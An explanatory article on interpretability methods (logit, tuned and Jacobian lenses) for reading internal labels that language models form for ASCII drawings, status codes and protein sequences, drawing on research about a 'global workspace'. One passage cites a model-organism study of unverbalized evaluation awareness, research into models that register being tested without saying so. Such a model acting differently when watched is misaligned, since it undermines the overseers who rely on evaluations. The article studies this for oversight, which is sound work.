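# How Language Models Label ASCII Art, Error Codes and Other Non-Linguistic Inputs Internally

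## What it means for a model to label an input internally

A language model labels an input internally when it forms something like a name for that input on the way to its output. The label is a pattern of activity that researchers can decode into a word, even though the word appears nowhere in the prompt and the model is not about to write it. One question in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models, is whether models form such labels for text that is not language in the ordinary sense. Models receive a good deal of such text, including three-digit status codes in server logs, program bugs that no comment mentions, proteins written as strings of letters, and pictures made of punctuation.

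A small drawing is enough to show the idea.

```
    ________
   /        \
  |  @    @  |
  |    ^     |
  |   \__/   |
   \________/
```

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran an ASCII drawing of a face through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and read the model's intermediate layers with several methods. The drawing contains no words, and a model that has read as far as the first eye has mostly blank space to predict next. The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's output predictions, returned whitespace. The Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce now or later, returned a coherent series of words identifying the picture as a face. These results are compatible, since the whitespace is what comes next in the text and the words describe what the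 text depicts.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model splits its input into tokens, which can be words, word fragments, digits or symbols. In a drawing, a token might be a single @ or a run of spaces. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some components of a layer process each position separately, while attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at an eye in a drawing can therefore hold information about the top of the head two lines above.

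The two ends of the stack are easy to interpret. At the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than which token stands at that position. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a normalisation step,

scores = W_U · h_final

where h_final is the final vector and W_U the unembedding. Each token has its own row in W_U, and its score is the inner product of that row with h_final. A token therefore scores high when the vector points in roughly the direction of its row. In the layers between, the vector is no longer a mere record of the current token and not yet a prediction, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it holds.

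Most of them assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A feature is a direction that stands for one property, and its activation on an input measures how far the vector extends along it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues from this assumption that when a computation has several serial steps, its intermediate results should be directions in the residual stream. The computation must keep those results somewhere, and the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers. This argument gives us reason to expect internal labels, at least where the label is a step towards something else. It is less obvious whether "face" is a step towards predicting a run of spaces. It may be, because noses come below eyes, and so any representation of what a drawing is would help a model predict the next row.

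Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that they train on the model's activations. It rebuilds an activation x as

x̂ = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x)

where W_enc measures how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W_dec adds the surviving features back together. Training favours reconstructions that use few features at a time. The dictionary can be very large; one that Gurnee and colleagues examined, halfway through the model's depth, has a million entries.

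An SAE finds directions, called features, but doesn't name them. A person or another model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an "eyes" feature that is active on the eyes of a character drawing. The word "eyes" is the researchers' summary of where the feature is active. The feature is an internal label only if the same direction also pushes the model towards producing the word "eyes", which is a separate question.

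### Where the meaning of an input comes from

Inputs without words get their meaning in different ways, and the difference affects what a readout can show.

Some non-linguistic inputs get their meaning from convention. A web server returns 404 when it cannot find a page, and a program returns exit code 0 when it succeeds, but nothing in the numerals suggests either. One or two tokens carry the whole meaning, and the training text of any large model repeatedly pairs those tokens with their explanations, so a readout of "missing" on 404 could reflect only that association. Faults in program code also depend on convention, because the rules of the programming language make the line wrong. But the model has to relate several lines to one another before it can apply the rule, so simple lookup is rarely enough.

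In a drawing, meaning comes from arrangement. An @ represents an eye only when it is in the right place. The same is true of SVG, a format that describes a picture as code listing circles and curves with their coordinates. A small black circle is an eye because of where it lies inside a larger one. A language model receives either format as a single stream of tokens, and no single token contains the layout, so the model must work it out from line breaks and character counts in ASCII art or from the coordinates in SVG. Tarng and colleagues found that their eyes feature is inactive on a lone @ but activates when the top of a head is drawn above it.

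Biologists write each amino acid in a protein sequence as a letter by convention, but the protein's function depends on how the chain folds, not on a convention. A language model can learn that function only through regularities in its training data, where similar sequences appear near descriptions of their role. One of the prompts in Gurnee and colleagues' paper contains the sequence of a green fluorescent protein, which is among the most widely reproduced in biology. If the readout is correct, the model may have memorized that sequence or learned a regularity across many proteins, and the readout alone can't show which.

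Finally, a symbol can take its meaning from the prompt itself. A pattern task might put # before every edible thing and % before every tool, meanings the marks have only in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used a related set-up. Their prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, stated that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, and asked for a single letter. Choosing A counted as repeating only because A came last. The Jacobian lens returned "repeat" and "continuation" after the happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after the sad one. However, the prompt had named both strategies, so the words that also appear in it show the model selecting between terms it had been given, which is informative but falls short of an internal label in the strict sense.

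### The definition and its near neighbours

An internal label is an internal representation that decodes to a word naming what the input is or means, when that word is neither in the input nor about to be output. These conditions exclude several things that look much the same in a table of readouts.

The most trivial explanation for an apparent label is that the model copied it from text in the input. If an SVG file contains the comment "left eye", a readout of "eye" may be a copy of the comment. A file name or a variable called `smile` would cause the same problem. Tarng and colleagues removed all comments and descriptions from their drawings for this reason, and any test of labelling needs the same precaution.

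A prediction of coming text is harder to distinguish from a label, because every language model makes such predictions and they dominate its last few layers. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the fragment "ook", middle layers gave "orange" and the final layers gave "edly", the next piece of the word. Predictions can also reach well past the next token. When the model completes a rhyming couplet, its planned rhyme word "fight" is readable at the start of the second line, several words before it appears. Calling this plan for the output a label for the first line would stretch the term too far. Researchers can check for such predictions by looking at what the model goes on to write.

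Some detectors respond reliably to a property but decode to nothing relevant. Gurnee and colleagues studied SAE features that include one for the loop variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. A person can describe both exactly, but the top words the Jacobian lens gives for them are unrelated to what they detect. Most features are like this. When features that merely drive the next word are excluded, the share whose directions point sharply at a few words peaks at about 15% of the dictionary.

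If someone asks what the drawing shows and the model answers "a face", the question may have prompted the label, so the answer does not show that the label was already present. The same paper tests this by placing different questions before the same passage. When instructed to predict the next word, the model correctly kept to the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readouts. "Past" did appear while the model read the passage after a question about when the events took place. Showing that a model labels drawings unprompted therefore requires a prompt that does not ask what they are.

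Because the definition uses the word "decodes", whether an input counts as labeled also depends on the decoding method. The whitespace and the face came from the same model on the same prompt, but a researcher using only the tuned lens would have reported no label. Failing to find a label is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. The basic Jacobian lens covers only words that are single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot".

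### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a middle layer "represents a face" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

| Claim | What it asserts about the drawing | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Activations differ systematically between faces and other drawings | A probe, meaning a simple classifier trained on activations, separates new drawings that match in characters and line lengths |
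| Nameable | Part of that difference lies along a direction that can lead the model to produce "face" | The direction decodes to the word across many contexts, and adding it makes the model report a face when asked |
| Active | That direction is strongly present on this drawing, with no question about it | The word ranks high here and does not on a scrambled copy |
| Used | What the model does next depends on it | Changing this direction changes the behaviour, and an equally large change elsewhere does not |

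A model can encode a face in ASCII art without being able to name it. A probe that tells faces from scrambled drawings almost perfectly may have found a direction that tracks the symmetry of the slashes, or a mixture of layout properties that no word in the model's vocabulary describes. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe may pick up information that the model encodes but does not itself use. They split the activation that distinguishes one concept from a hundred others into a part expressible as a few word directions and a remainder. The expressible part held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when the model had silently picked an item from a category, swapping that part for another item's moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. Similarly, most of what distinguishes faces inside the model could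 have little influence on what the model can report.

A concept that the model can name also doesn't have to be active on a given drawing. Any capable model has some representation of faces that leads to the word "face", if only from novels and medical textbooks. That representation may still be absent while the model tracks margins and fills in blanks in a drawing. Grammatical tense is a measured example. A past-tense sentence moved a tense probe in Sonnet 4.5 by about six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking, even though the model easily names the tense when asked.

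Suppose "face" ranks high at the row of the eyes, but when an experimenter replaces its direction with that of "house", the model still predicts the same run of spaces. The label was active but did not affect that prediction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, compares such a label to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the same label can affect one task and not another. On Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the famous author that the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A claim that a model uses a label should therefore specify the task.

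A property of the input can also affect the output when the model's label for it does not. The model continued in Spanish because information about the language reached its output by some other route. Similarly, it might place a mouth correctly below two eyes by relying on geometry that has no name, while the "face" label is active but has no effect.

Showing that the model uses its label for the drawing would require a task that depends on the label. For example, a researcher could ask what the thing in the picture might wear in bright sun, swap the internal label "face" for "foot", and check whether the answer changes from sunglasses to sandals. Gurnee and colleagues ran swaps like this on animals, countries and languages, but for the face they only read the label. Tarng and colleagues did intervene on drawings, and got the model to draw a frown by pushing against a "say smile" feature.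 This is good evidence that the feature's direction can shape a drawing, but it leaves open whether the model relies on that direction without intervention.

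## Reading words off a model's activations

At the eye of the drawn face, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens started from the same vector, yet one returned whitespace and the other returned words for a face. A lens is a method that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens. The three main lenses all finish by sending a vector through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. They differ in what they do to the vector first:

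readout = softmax(W_U · norm(M · h + b))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some middle layer, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix M and the fixed vector b make up the lens. The logit lens leaves h unchanged, so M is the identity matrix and b is zero. The tuned lens learns M and b by training. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates M from the model's gradients and leaves b at zero.

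### The logit lens

The simplest lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020). The lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it had come out of the last layer. The post applies it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Vectors from the middle layers often decoded to sensible guesses at the next word.

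Intermediate readouts would be meaningless if a model rotated its vectors between one layer and the next, which it could do without losing any information. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a layer that changes little is easy to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep the coordinates roughly constant from layer to layer.

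Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put the assumption into an equation. If F_i is what layer i adds to the stream, then

h_final = h_l + F_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L

and the logit lens sets every F to zero. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

In GPT-2, these predictions improved with depth. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and the remaining layers refined the guess. After the fragment "aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, an intermediate layer predicted "autoreceptor", while the model's final prediction was "autoregressive". These are all guesses about the next token, not descriptions of the input. The post warns that activations probably hold information that no ranking of tokens would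 reveal.

In one of its examples, the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, so the word must have been available somewhere in the model. But at the position of the prediction, the logit lens ranked "plasma" low until the last few layers. The readout at one position can therefore miss a word that is available to the model at another.

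The logit lens worked less well on later models. Belrose and colleagues found that it recovered few plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself. On a drawing that uses "@" for an eye, a readout like that would just repeat the "@", which tells us nothing about how the model interprets it.

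They also found that the readout is biased towards particular words. They averaged each layer's readout over a large body of text and compared it with the model's true output, averaged the same way. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters. By comparison, the gap between the averaged outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. A bias of 4 to 5 bits will make some words rank high whatever the text is about, and a reader who sees one of them in the readout for a drawing could easily mistake it for a label.

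They attribute this to the coordinates shifting with depth. The vectors' statistical pattern differs more between layers that are further apart, and it often changes sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions also have very large values at some layers but not at others. An unembedding made for the final layer's coordinates therefore gives misleading results when applied to earlier layers.

### The tuned lens

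The remedy in the same paper is to learn a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the final layer. Training begins with A_l as the identity, so the lens starts out as a logit lens. The researchers freeze the model, run ordinary text through it, and adjust A_l and b_l until the lens's distribution over next tokens matches the model's final distribution as closely as possible. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

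The tuned lens does what it was designed to do. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased towards particular words. It also read sensible predictions from GPT-Neo at layers where the logit lens gave unintelligible ones.

Belrose and colleagues had a good reason to train the tuned lens on the model's output rather than on human labels. A probe trained on human labels can learn to extract facts that the model never computed, whereas a lens trained to copy the model's output isn't rewarded for adding anything. But this makes the tuned lens poor at finding internal labels, because the model is not about to output them. At the eye of the drawing, where the model's output is whitespace, training would penalize any probability the lens assigned to "face", so a perfect tuned lens would return whitespace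 there in every layer.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the J-lens to answer a different question: which words an activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across contexts.

The method rests on small disturbances. If we nudge the vector at layer l and position t, the final vectors at that position and at later ones shift slightly. For a small enough nudge the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian, written ∂h_final,t'/∂h_l,t, records the proportions. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector at position t' for each unit of change in the j-th number of the middle vector at position t. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

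J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t]

The average runs over starting positions t, over all positions t' ≥ t, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. The readout is then

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

Backpropagation, which also computes gradients when a model learns, gives the Jacobians directly, so the lens needs no training objective. This takes one backward pass for each dimension of the final vector. In the default lens for Sonnet 4.5, the gradients stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The Jacobians have to be computed once per model. After that, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding.

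A toy model with two dimensions, two tokens and no normalisation shows the mechanics. Its middle vector is h = (1, 2), and its unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "face" and (0, 2) for "line". The layers above swap the two coordinates, so J turns (1, 2) into (2, 1).

| Lens | Vector sent to the unembedding | Score for "face" | Score for "line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 2) | 2·1 + 0·2 = 2 | 0·1 + 2·2 = 4 |
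| J-lens | (2, 1) | 2·2 + 0·1 = 4 | 0·2 + 2·1 = 2 |

Softmax turns the scores 4 and 2 into a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or about 0.88, for "face". The logit lens gives "face" only 0.12 because it decodes the second coordinate as "line". That decoding is correct at the end of the model, but at this layer the second coordinate leads to "face".

We can also multiply W_U by J_l before applying the result to h. Each row of W_U · J_l is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer l that makes the model more likely to output a particular token, on average over contexts. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for "face" is (0, 2), which is the same direction that the logit lens assigns to "line".

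### Why the average runs over many contexts

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts because a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to express a concept with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. The average is less faithful to any one prompt than that prompt's own Jacobian would be.

Suppose that in the toy model, the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 4) on one prompt, and (0, 1) and (1, −4) on another. Both matrices contain the swap, but the second coordinate also pushes strongly towards "line" in the first context and strongly against it in the second. Applied to h, the first matrix gives (2, 9), so "line" scores 18 and "face" scores 4. With the second matrix, "line" scores −14 and "face" still scores 4. Averaging the two matrices leaves the plain swap, which returns the scores to 4 for "face" and 2 for "line". The effect on "face" survives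 averaging because it is the same in both contexts.

Something similar should hold for a real drawing. If a direction represents faces, then inside a character drawing it presumably has an immediate effect on how many spaces come next or which slash closes the jaw. A Jacobian taken from that drawing alone would mostly link the direction to spaces and slashes. In novels, news reports and medical notes, the same direction has other local effects, but their shared effect is to make "face" and similar words more likely.

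Counting later positions also matters because a model that has recognised a drawing may not output its name until someone asks, many tokens later. In practice, though, Gurnee and colleagues got fairly consistent results when they counted only the current position or only later ones, held the attention patterns fixed, or used medians instead of means. With ten prompts, the J-lens already beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and increasing the number to a thousand improved it modestly.

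The J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with one linear map. Because the map is an average and real layers are not linear, only an intervention can show what those layers will do with a particular activation on a particular prompt. The lens is also limited to single-token words, unless researchers use one of its multi-token extensions.

### The three lenses on a drawing and a protein

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six prompts, including the ASCII face and the amino-acid sequence of the fluorescent protein. On both of these, the J-lens produced coherent intermediate words, the tuned lens produced only a prediction of what came next (for the protein, the next amino-acid letter), and the logit lens produced mostly noise. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token.

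The logit lens fails because it uses the wrong directions to look for tokens. At around 38% of the model's depth, the logit-lens and J-lens vectors for the same token are almost perpendicular on average. Their cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular vectors, 1 for vectors that point the same way) then rises to about 0.7 over the next 20% of the depth. Before this rise, searching for "face" along its logit-lens vector means searching in nearly the wrong direction. A text prompt in the same comparison, with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", shows the usual pattern. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

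This doesn't fully explain why the readouts for the drawing and the protein stayed noisy until almost the final layer, while "Mars" became readable well before then. This is only a guess, but words that describe an input may fade sooner, or be weaker in the upper layers, when the next token is a blank or a letter that doesn't depend on them directly.

The tuned lens has a different problem, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as being too good at its job. Even an early layer often shows what kind of token is coming, and the lens can then give the most likely token of that kind at every layer from there on. On the "Mars" prompt, it gave "red" from 38% of the depth. Similarly, some letter is a safe prediction once a layer shows that the text is an amino-acid sequence, and whitespace is a safe prediction in a drawing made largely of blanks. The intermediate "Mars" did appear in some layers,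 ranked below predictions of the output, so whitespace in first place doesn't rule out "face" further down.

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens almost entirely because it adds b, a vector that is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix A is close to the identity there, and that removing b made its readouts nearly the same as those of the logit lens. Suppose that in the toy model A is the identity and b is (0, 3). Then h = (1, 2) becomes (1, 5), and "line" scores higher, by 10 to 2. A different vector, (2, 1), becomes (2, 4), and "line" again scores higher, by 8 to 4. If "line" is a common token, such a lens will predict well on average but reveal very little about either vector.

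These side-by-side readouts are better evidence of how the lenses fail than of how often they fail. Gurnee and colleagues chose the six prompts to illustrate the two failures, so we can't infer from one face and one protein how often the J-lens would succeed on other drawings or sequences.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides a small check from outside Anthropic. It applies the logit lens and the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers the logit lens gave continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before the readout changed to "legs" and "claws". The J-lens's advantage on text therefore isn't limited to Claude, at least on this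 one prompt, but the explainer doesn't test a drawing.

### How often each lens finds a known concept

To measure how often a lens recovers the right concept, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, named multihop, association, multilingual, order-of-operations, poetry and typo. In each prompt, the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one token position per prompt in advance and looked for the concept there. A lens recovers the concept at k if the word is among its top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the fraction of concepts it recovers. To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@k against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

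The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the readout position comes just before a full stop or a line break, so the next token is unrelated to the concept. Similarly, the next token inside a drawing is usually a space, so the tuned lens's whitespace on the face looks like a regular failure rather than an accident of that prompt.

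However, the six sets only test concepts that a model infers from words or sums, and the intermediates are all single tokens. None of the sets contains a drawing or a protein. The J-lens could plausibly also work on pictures made of punctuation, since it isn't built for a particular type of input, but the evidence for non-linguistic inputs is still only a handful of examples.

The score is also lenient, because the right word counts if it appears at any layer. The paper uses 25 layers spread evenly through the model, so a lens gets up to 25 chances on each prompt. The score measures how often the right word appears, not how many wrong words appear with it. This is harmless when the researcher already knows the right word, but someone using a lens on an unfamiliar amino-acid sequence has to decide which of the ten or twenty words in the list to believe.

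The ranking changes on the tuned lens's own measure, agreement with the model's actual next-token prediction. The tuned lens does best at every depth, and the J-lens does worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength of the J-lens, since a lens that anticipates the output tends to hide what leads up to it. I think the tuned lens suits a researcher who wants to know when a model settles on its next token, but not one who wants to know what else the model has worked out. Interventions also support using the J-lens for that second purpose, because its directions changed the model's behaviour more than those of the other lenses did.

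### The J-space

The J-lens has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than the residual stream has dimensions. Together these vectors span the space, so any activation can be written as a mixture of them, usually in many different ways. Saying that an activation "contains" J-lens vectors is therefore meaningless without a further condition.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a sum of at most k J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k at 25 or below. The set is a collection of cones that meet at the origin, one for each choice of k vectors. Despite its name, it is not a vector space, because two points in it can add up to a point outside it.

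In the toy model, the J-lens vectors are (0, 2) for "face" and (2, 0) for "line". If k is 1, the J-space consists of two rays, one up the vertical axis and one along the horizontal. The activation (1, 2) lies on neither. The nearest point on either ray is (0, 2), the "face" vector itself, so that is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (1, 0). If k is 2, the J-space is the whole upper-right quarter of the plane, which contains the activation, so there is no remainder. The result depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that the choice of k is somewhat arbitrary.

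In a real model, a step-by-step fitting procedure searches for the mixture. Its result differs slightly from a normal readout's ranked list. A ranking tends to put several forms of one word near the top because their vectors are similar, while the fitting procedure chooses each new vector to account for what the earlier ones leave unexplained. It can still select a near neighbour of the right word. In an arithmetic problem whose intermediate result was 21, it selected vectors that included those for "twent", 26 and 29.

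### How much the J-space holds

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues added them to the mixture one at a time and measured how much each improved the fit. A large dictionary always contains some vectors that fit by chance, so they repeated the procedure with an equally large set of random directions. Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors added before the next one would improve the fit less than the next random direction. It is near zero in the first third of the model, then levels off at a median of about 25 through the middle layers.

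Several of the top 25 words in a readout can come from the same idea. The experimenters showed the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After the single word "shark", the readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". A dozen facial words in the readout for a drawing may therefore all come from recognizing one thing, and a word for part of a face doesn't prove that the model has found that part in the picture.

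The J-space also accounts for little of the activation's variance. With as many vectors as the median occupancy, the mixture explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained, at every layer measured. Most of the variation in the vector at the eye of a drawing therefore lies outside what the J-lens can put into words, and line lengths and column positions may well be part of that remainder. *J-Space* cautions that the figure doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

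### The workspace layers

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, so that layer 38 lies 38% of the way through the model. In Sonnet 4.5 they place the workspace layers, where J-lens readouts name abstract content, at roughly 38 to 92. Several measurements support these boundaries:

- The geometry of the J-lens vectors, compared between every pair of layers, falls into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle stretch and a short final one.
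- Readouts are close to random in the first third. After that they become sharply peaked on a few tokens, and the peaks flatten again near the end.
- The top word tends to stay the same over neighbouring positions in the middle layers, more than chance would predict. It changes from token to token in the early and final layers.
- The top words almost never match the model's next token in the early layers, match it slightly more often through the middle, and match it far more often in the last few layers.

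Whether the top word persists is especially relevant to drawings, because a label for the whole picture should stay the same across a row of characters, while predictions of the next character should keep changing.

The upper boundary is less principled than the lower one. Gurnee and colleagues chose it after looking at the data, and they offer no definition that separates a word the model is working with from a word it is about to output. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear well inside the workspace layers. In an ASCII drawing, these predictions are easy to tell apart from the words the model is working with, because the next token is seldom a word.

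The lower boundary is harder to interpret because all four measurements use the J-lens. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that the J-lens can't read. The averaged Jacobian links each layer to the end of the model, and the early layers are furthest from the end. The J-lens vectors of the early layers also all lie within a small part of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the lens to distinguish tokens there.

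One experiment measured activations directly, without the J-lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the input vector for a country name with a blend of two countries' vectors. They varied the proportions gradually, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and measured how far the result lay from the activation for each country alone. In the early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly, so a 60:40 blend stayed roughly 60:40. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

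The boundary near layer 38 therefore reflects a change in the model itself and not the lens alone. The change is fairly gradual, since the switch between countries sharpened from about layer 21 to layer 42. Gurnee and colleagues also note that sampling only some layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are.

The experiment does not show what the early layers contain. When the input was an unblended country, its name began to appear in J-lens readouts after only a few layers, well before layer 38, so the lens can read at least some of what is in the early layers. But the country's name was already in the input, while a drawing doesn't contain the word for what it depicts. We would expect noise at layer 20 on an ASCII face if the model had not yet recognised the face, but also if it had recognised the face in a form that the J-lens misses.

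## When the words come from the reading method

The Jacobian lens returned words for a face when it read the ASCII drawing, but a lens returns some list of words for every activation. A sceptic could argue from this that the labels come from the method and not from the model:

1. A lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary.
2. It returns a ranking of those tokens for any vector, even a meaningless one.
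3. A person reads the ranking and picks out the words that suit the input.
4. Therefore, an apt word in a readout does not show that the model labelled the input.

The premises are largely true. The softmax at the end of a lens gives every token a probability for any input vector, and many published readouts are hand-picked examples. But the argument also assumes that fitting words would appear about as often if the model had formed no label, and researchers can test that assumption.

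### Readouts of meaningless vectors

Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and a meaningless vector gives them scores that follow a bell curve. The highest score will still be nearly four standard deviations above the average, because there are so many tokens. We therefore can't conclude much from a word's place at the top of the list until we know how high a score chance alone would produce.

Gurnee and colleagues measure how sharply a readout peaks with a statistic called excess kurtosis:

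κ = E[(s − s̄)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here s ranges over the token scores, s̄ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. κ is 0 for a bell curve. If five of the 10,000 tokens score 12 standard deviations above the rest, κ rises to about 8.6, because the fourth power gives extreme scores heavy weight. In Sonnet 4.5, κ stays near zero through the first third of the layers and then rises. The sceptic's account therefore fits the early layers well, but chance alone doesn't produce the peaks in the middle layers.

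The same statistic also applies to a single SAE feature. One feature in Sonnet 4.5 is active on phrases about numerical limits, such as "strictly positive", and has a κ of 20.9. Its top words are forms of "limit" in several languages, although the model is not about to write any of them. κ is only 0.3 and 0.5 for the two features whose top words had nothing to do with the countdown loops and page ranges they track. The second premise therefore matters in practice, because the lens can return irrelevant words even when a feature tracks something definite.

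A high κ doesn't guarantee a correct label. Features that only drive the next token also have sharply peaked readouts, so Gurnee and colleagues treat a high κ as necessary but not sufficient for a feature that carries an abstract concept.

In another control, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether J-lens vectors have a special role in the model or are merely a convenient dictionary for the researcher. They applied one random rotation to the whole set of vectors, which preserves every angle between them, and looked for attention heads that copy each set from one token position to another. The best heads for the real vectors copied them more strongly and faithfully than the best heads for the rotated vectors copied those. The model's weights therefore handle the J-lens directions differently from arbitrary ones with the same geometry. This supports the lens as a method, but it doesn't show whether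 "face" is the right word for a particular drawing.

### Choosing the words afterwards

*J-Space* remarks that a list containing "spider", its own example, looks convincing because we already know the intended answer. The reader also has many chances to find such a word. Suppose a drawing has 60 tokens and a researcher reads the top ten words for each at 14 layers, for a total of 8,400 entries. If 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 relate to faces, about four of the entries would be face words even if the readouts were random, so a single "nose" would mean nothing. A run of face words at the top of the list would be much harder to explain by chance, although neighbouring layers share most of their content, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

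Choosing the word and the position in advance removes most of this freedom. In the same imaginary vocabulary, one chosen word has about a 0.25% chance of reaching the top ten of a random readout in at least one of 25 layers. Gurnee and colleagues chose words and positions in advance for the six prompt sets on which the J-lens beat the other lenses, so generous interpretation can't explain those scores. But they presented the face and the protein as examples, without such a scoring rule.

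Even with a fixed list of words, the result depends on which words the researchers choose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict whether a model would emit a particular marker in its response. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531 with Anthropic's readout and 0.717 with an extended word list. The lens and the activations were the same in both cases, so someone using only Anthropic's readout would have concluded that the activations contained almost no signal.

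Choosing words in advance doesn't help if some words rank high on everything. Anthropic collected invited commentaries from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In his, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests that English tokens may have slightly longer unembedding vectors than their equivalents in other languages. Their scores would then vary more, so they would reach the top of a list more often. This could partly explain why English words appear in readouts of Chinese text.

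To check whether the words come from the reading method, researchers can compare inputs that differ only in the content of interest. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking of something else, the target concept appeared in a substantial fraction of readouts, compared with almost none when they left out the instruction. In one of their tests with different questions before the same passage, "adjective" or its abbreviation appeared at three positions when the question asked for the next word's part of speech, and at none when it asked for the next word itself. A constant bias towards certain words would have produced the same readouts in both conditions. For a drawing, the matched input would be a scrambled copy with the same characters, but the published readout of the face doesn't include this comparison.

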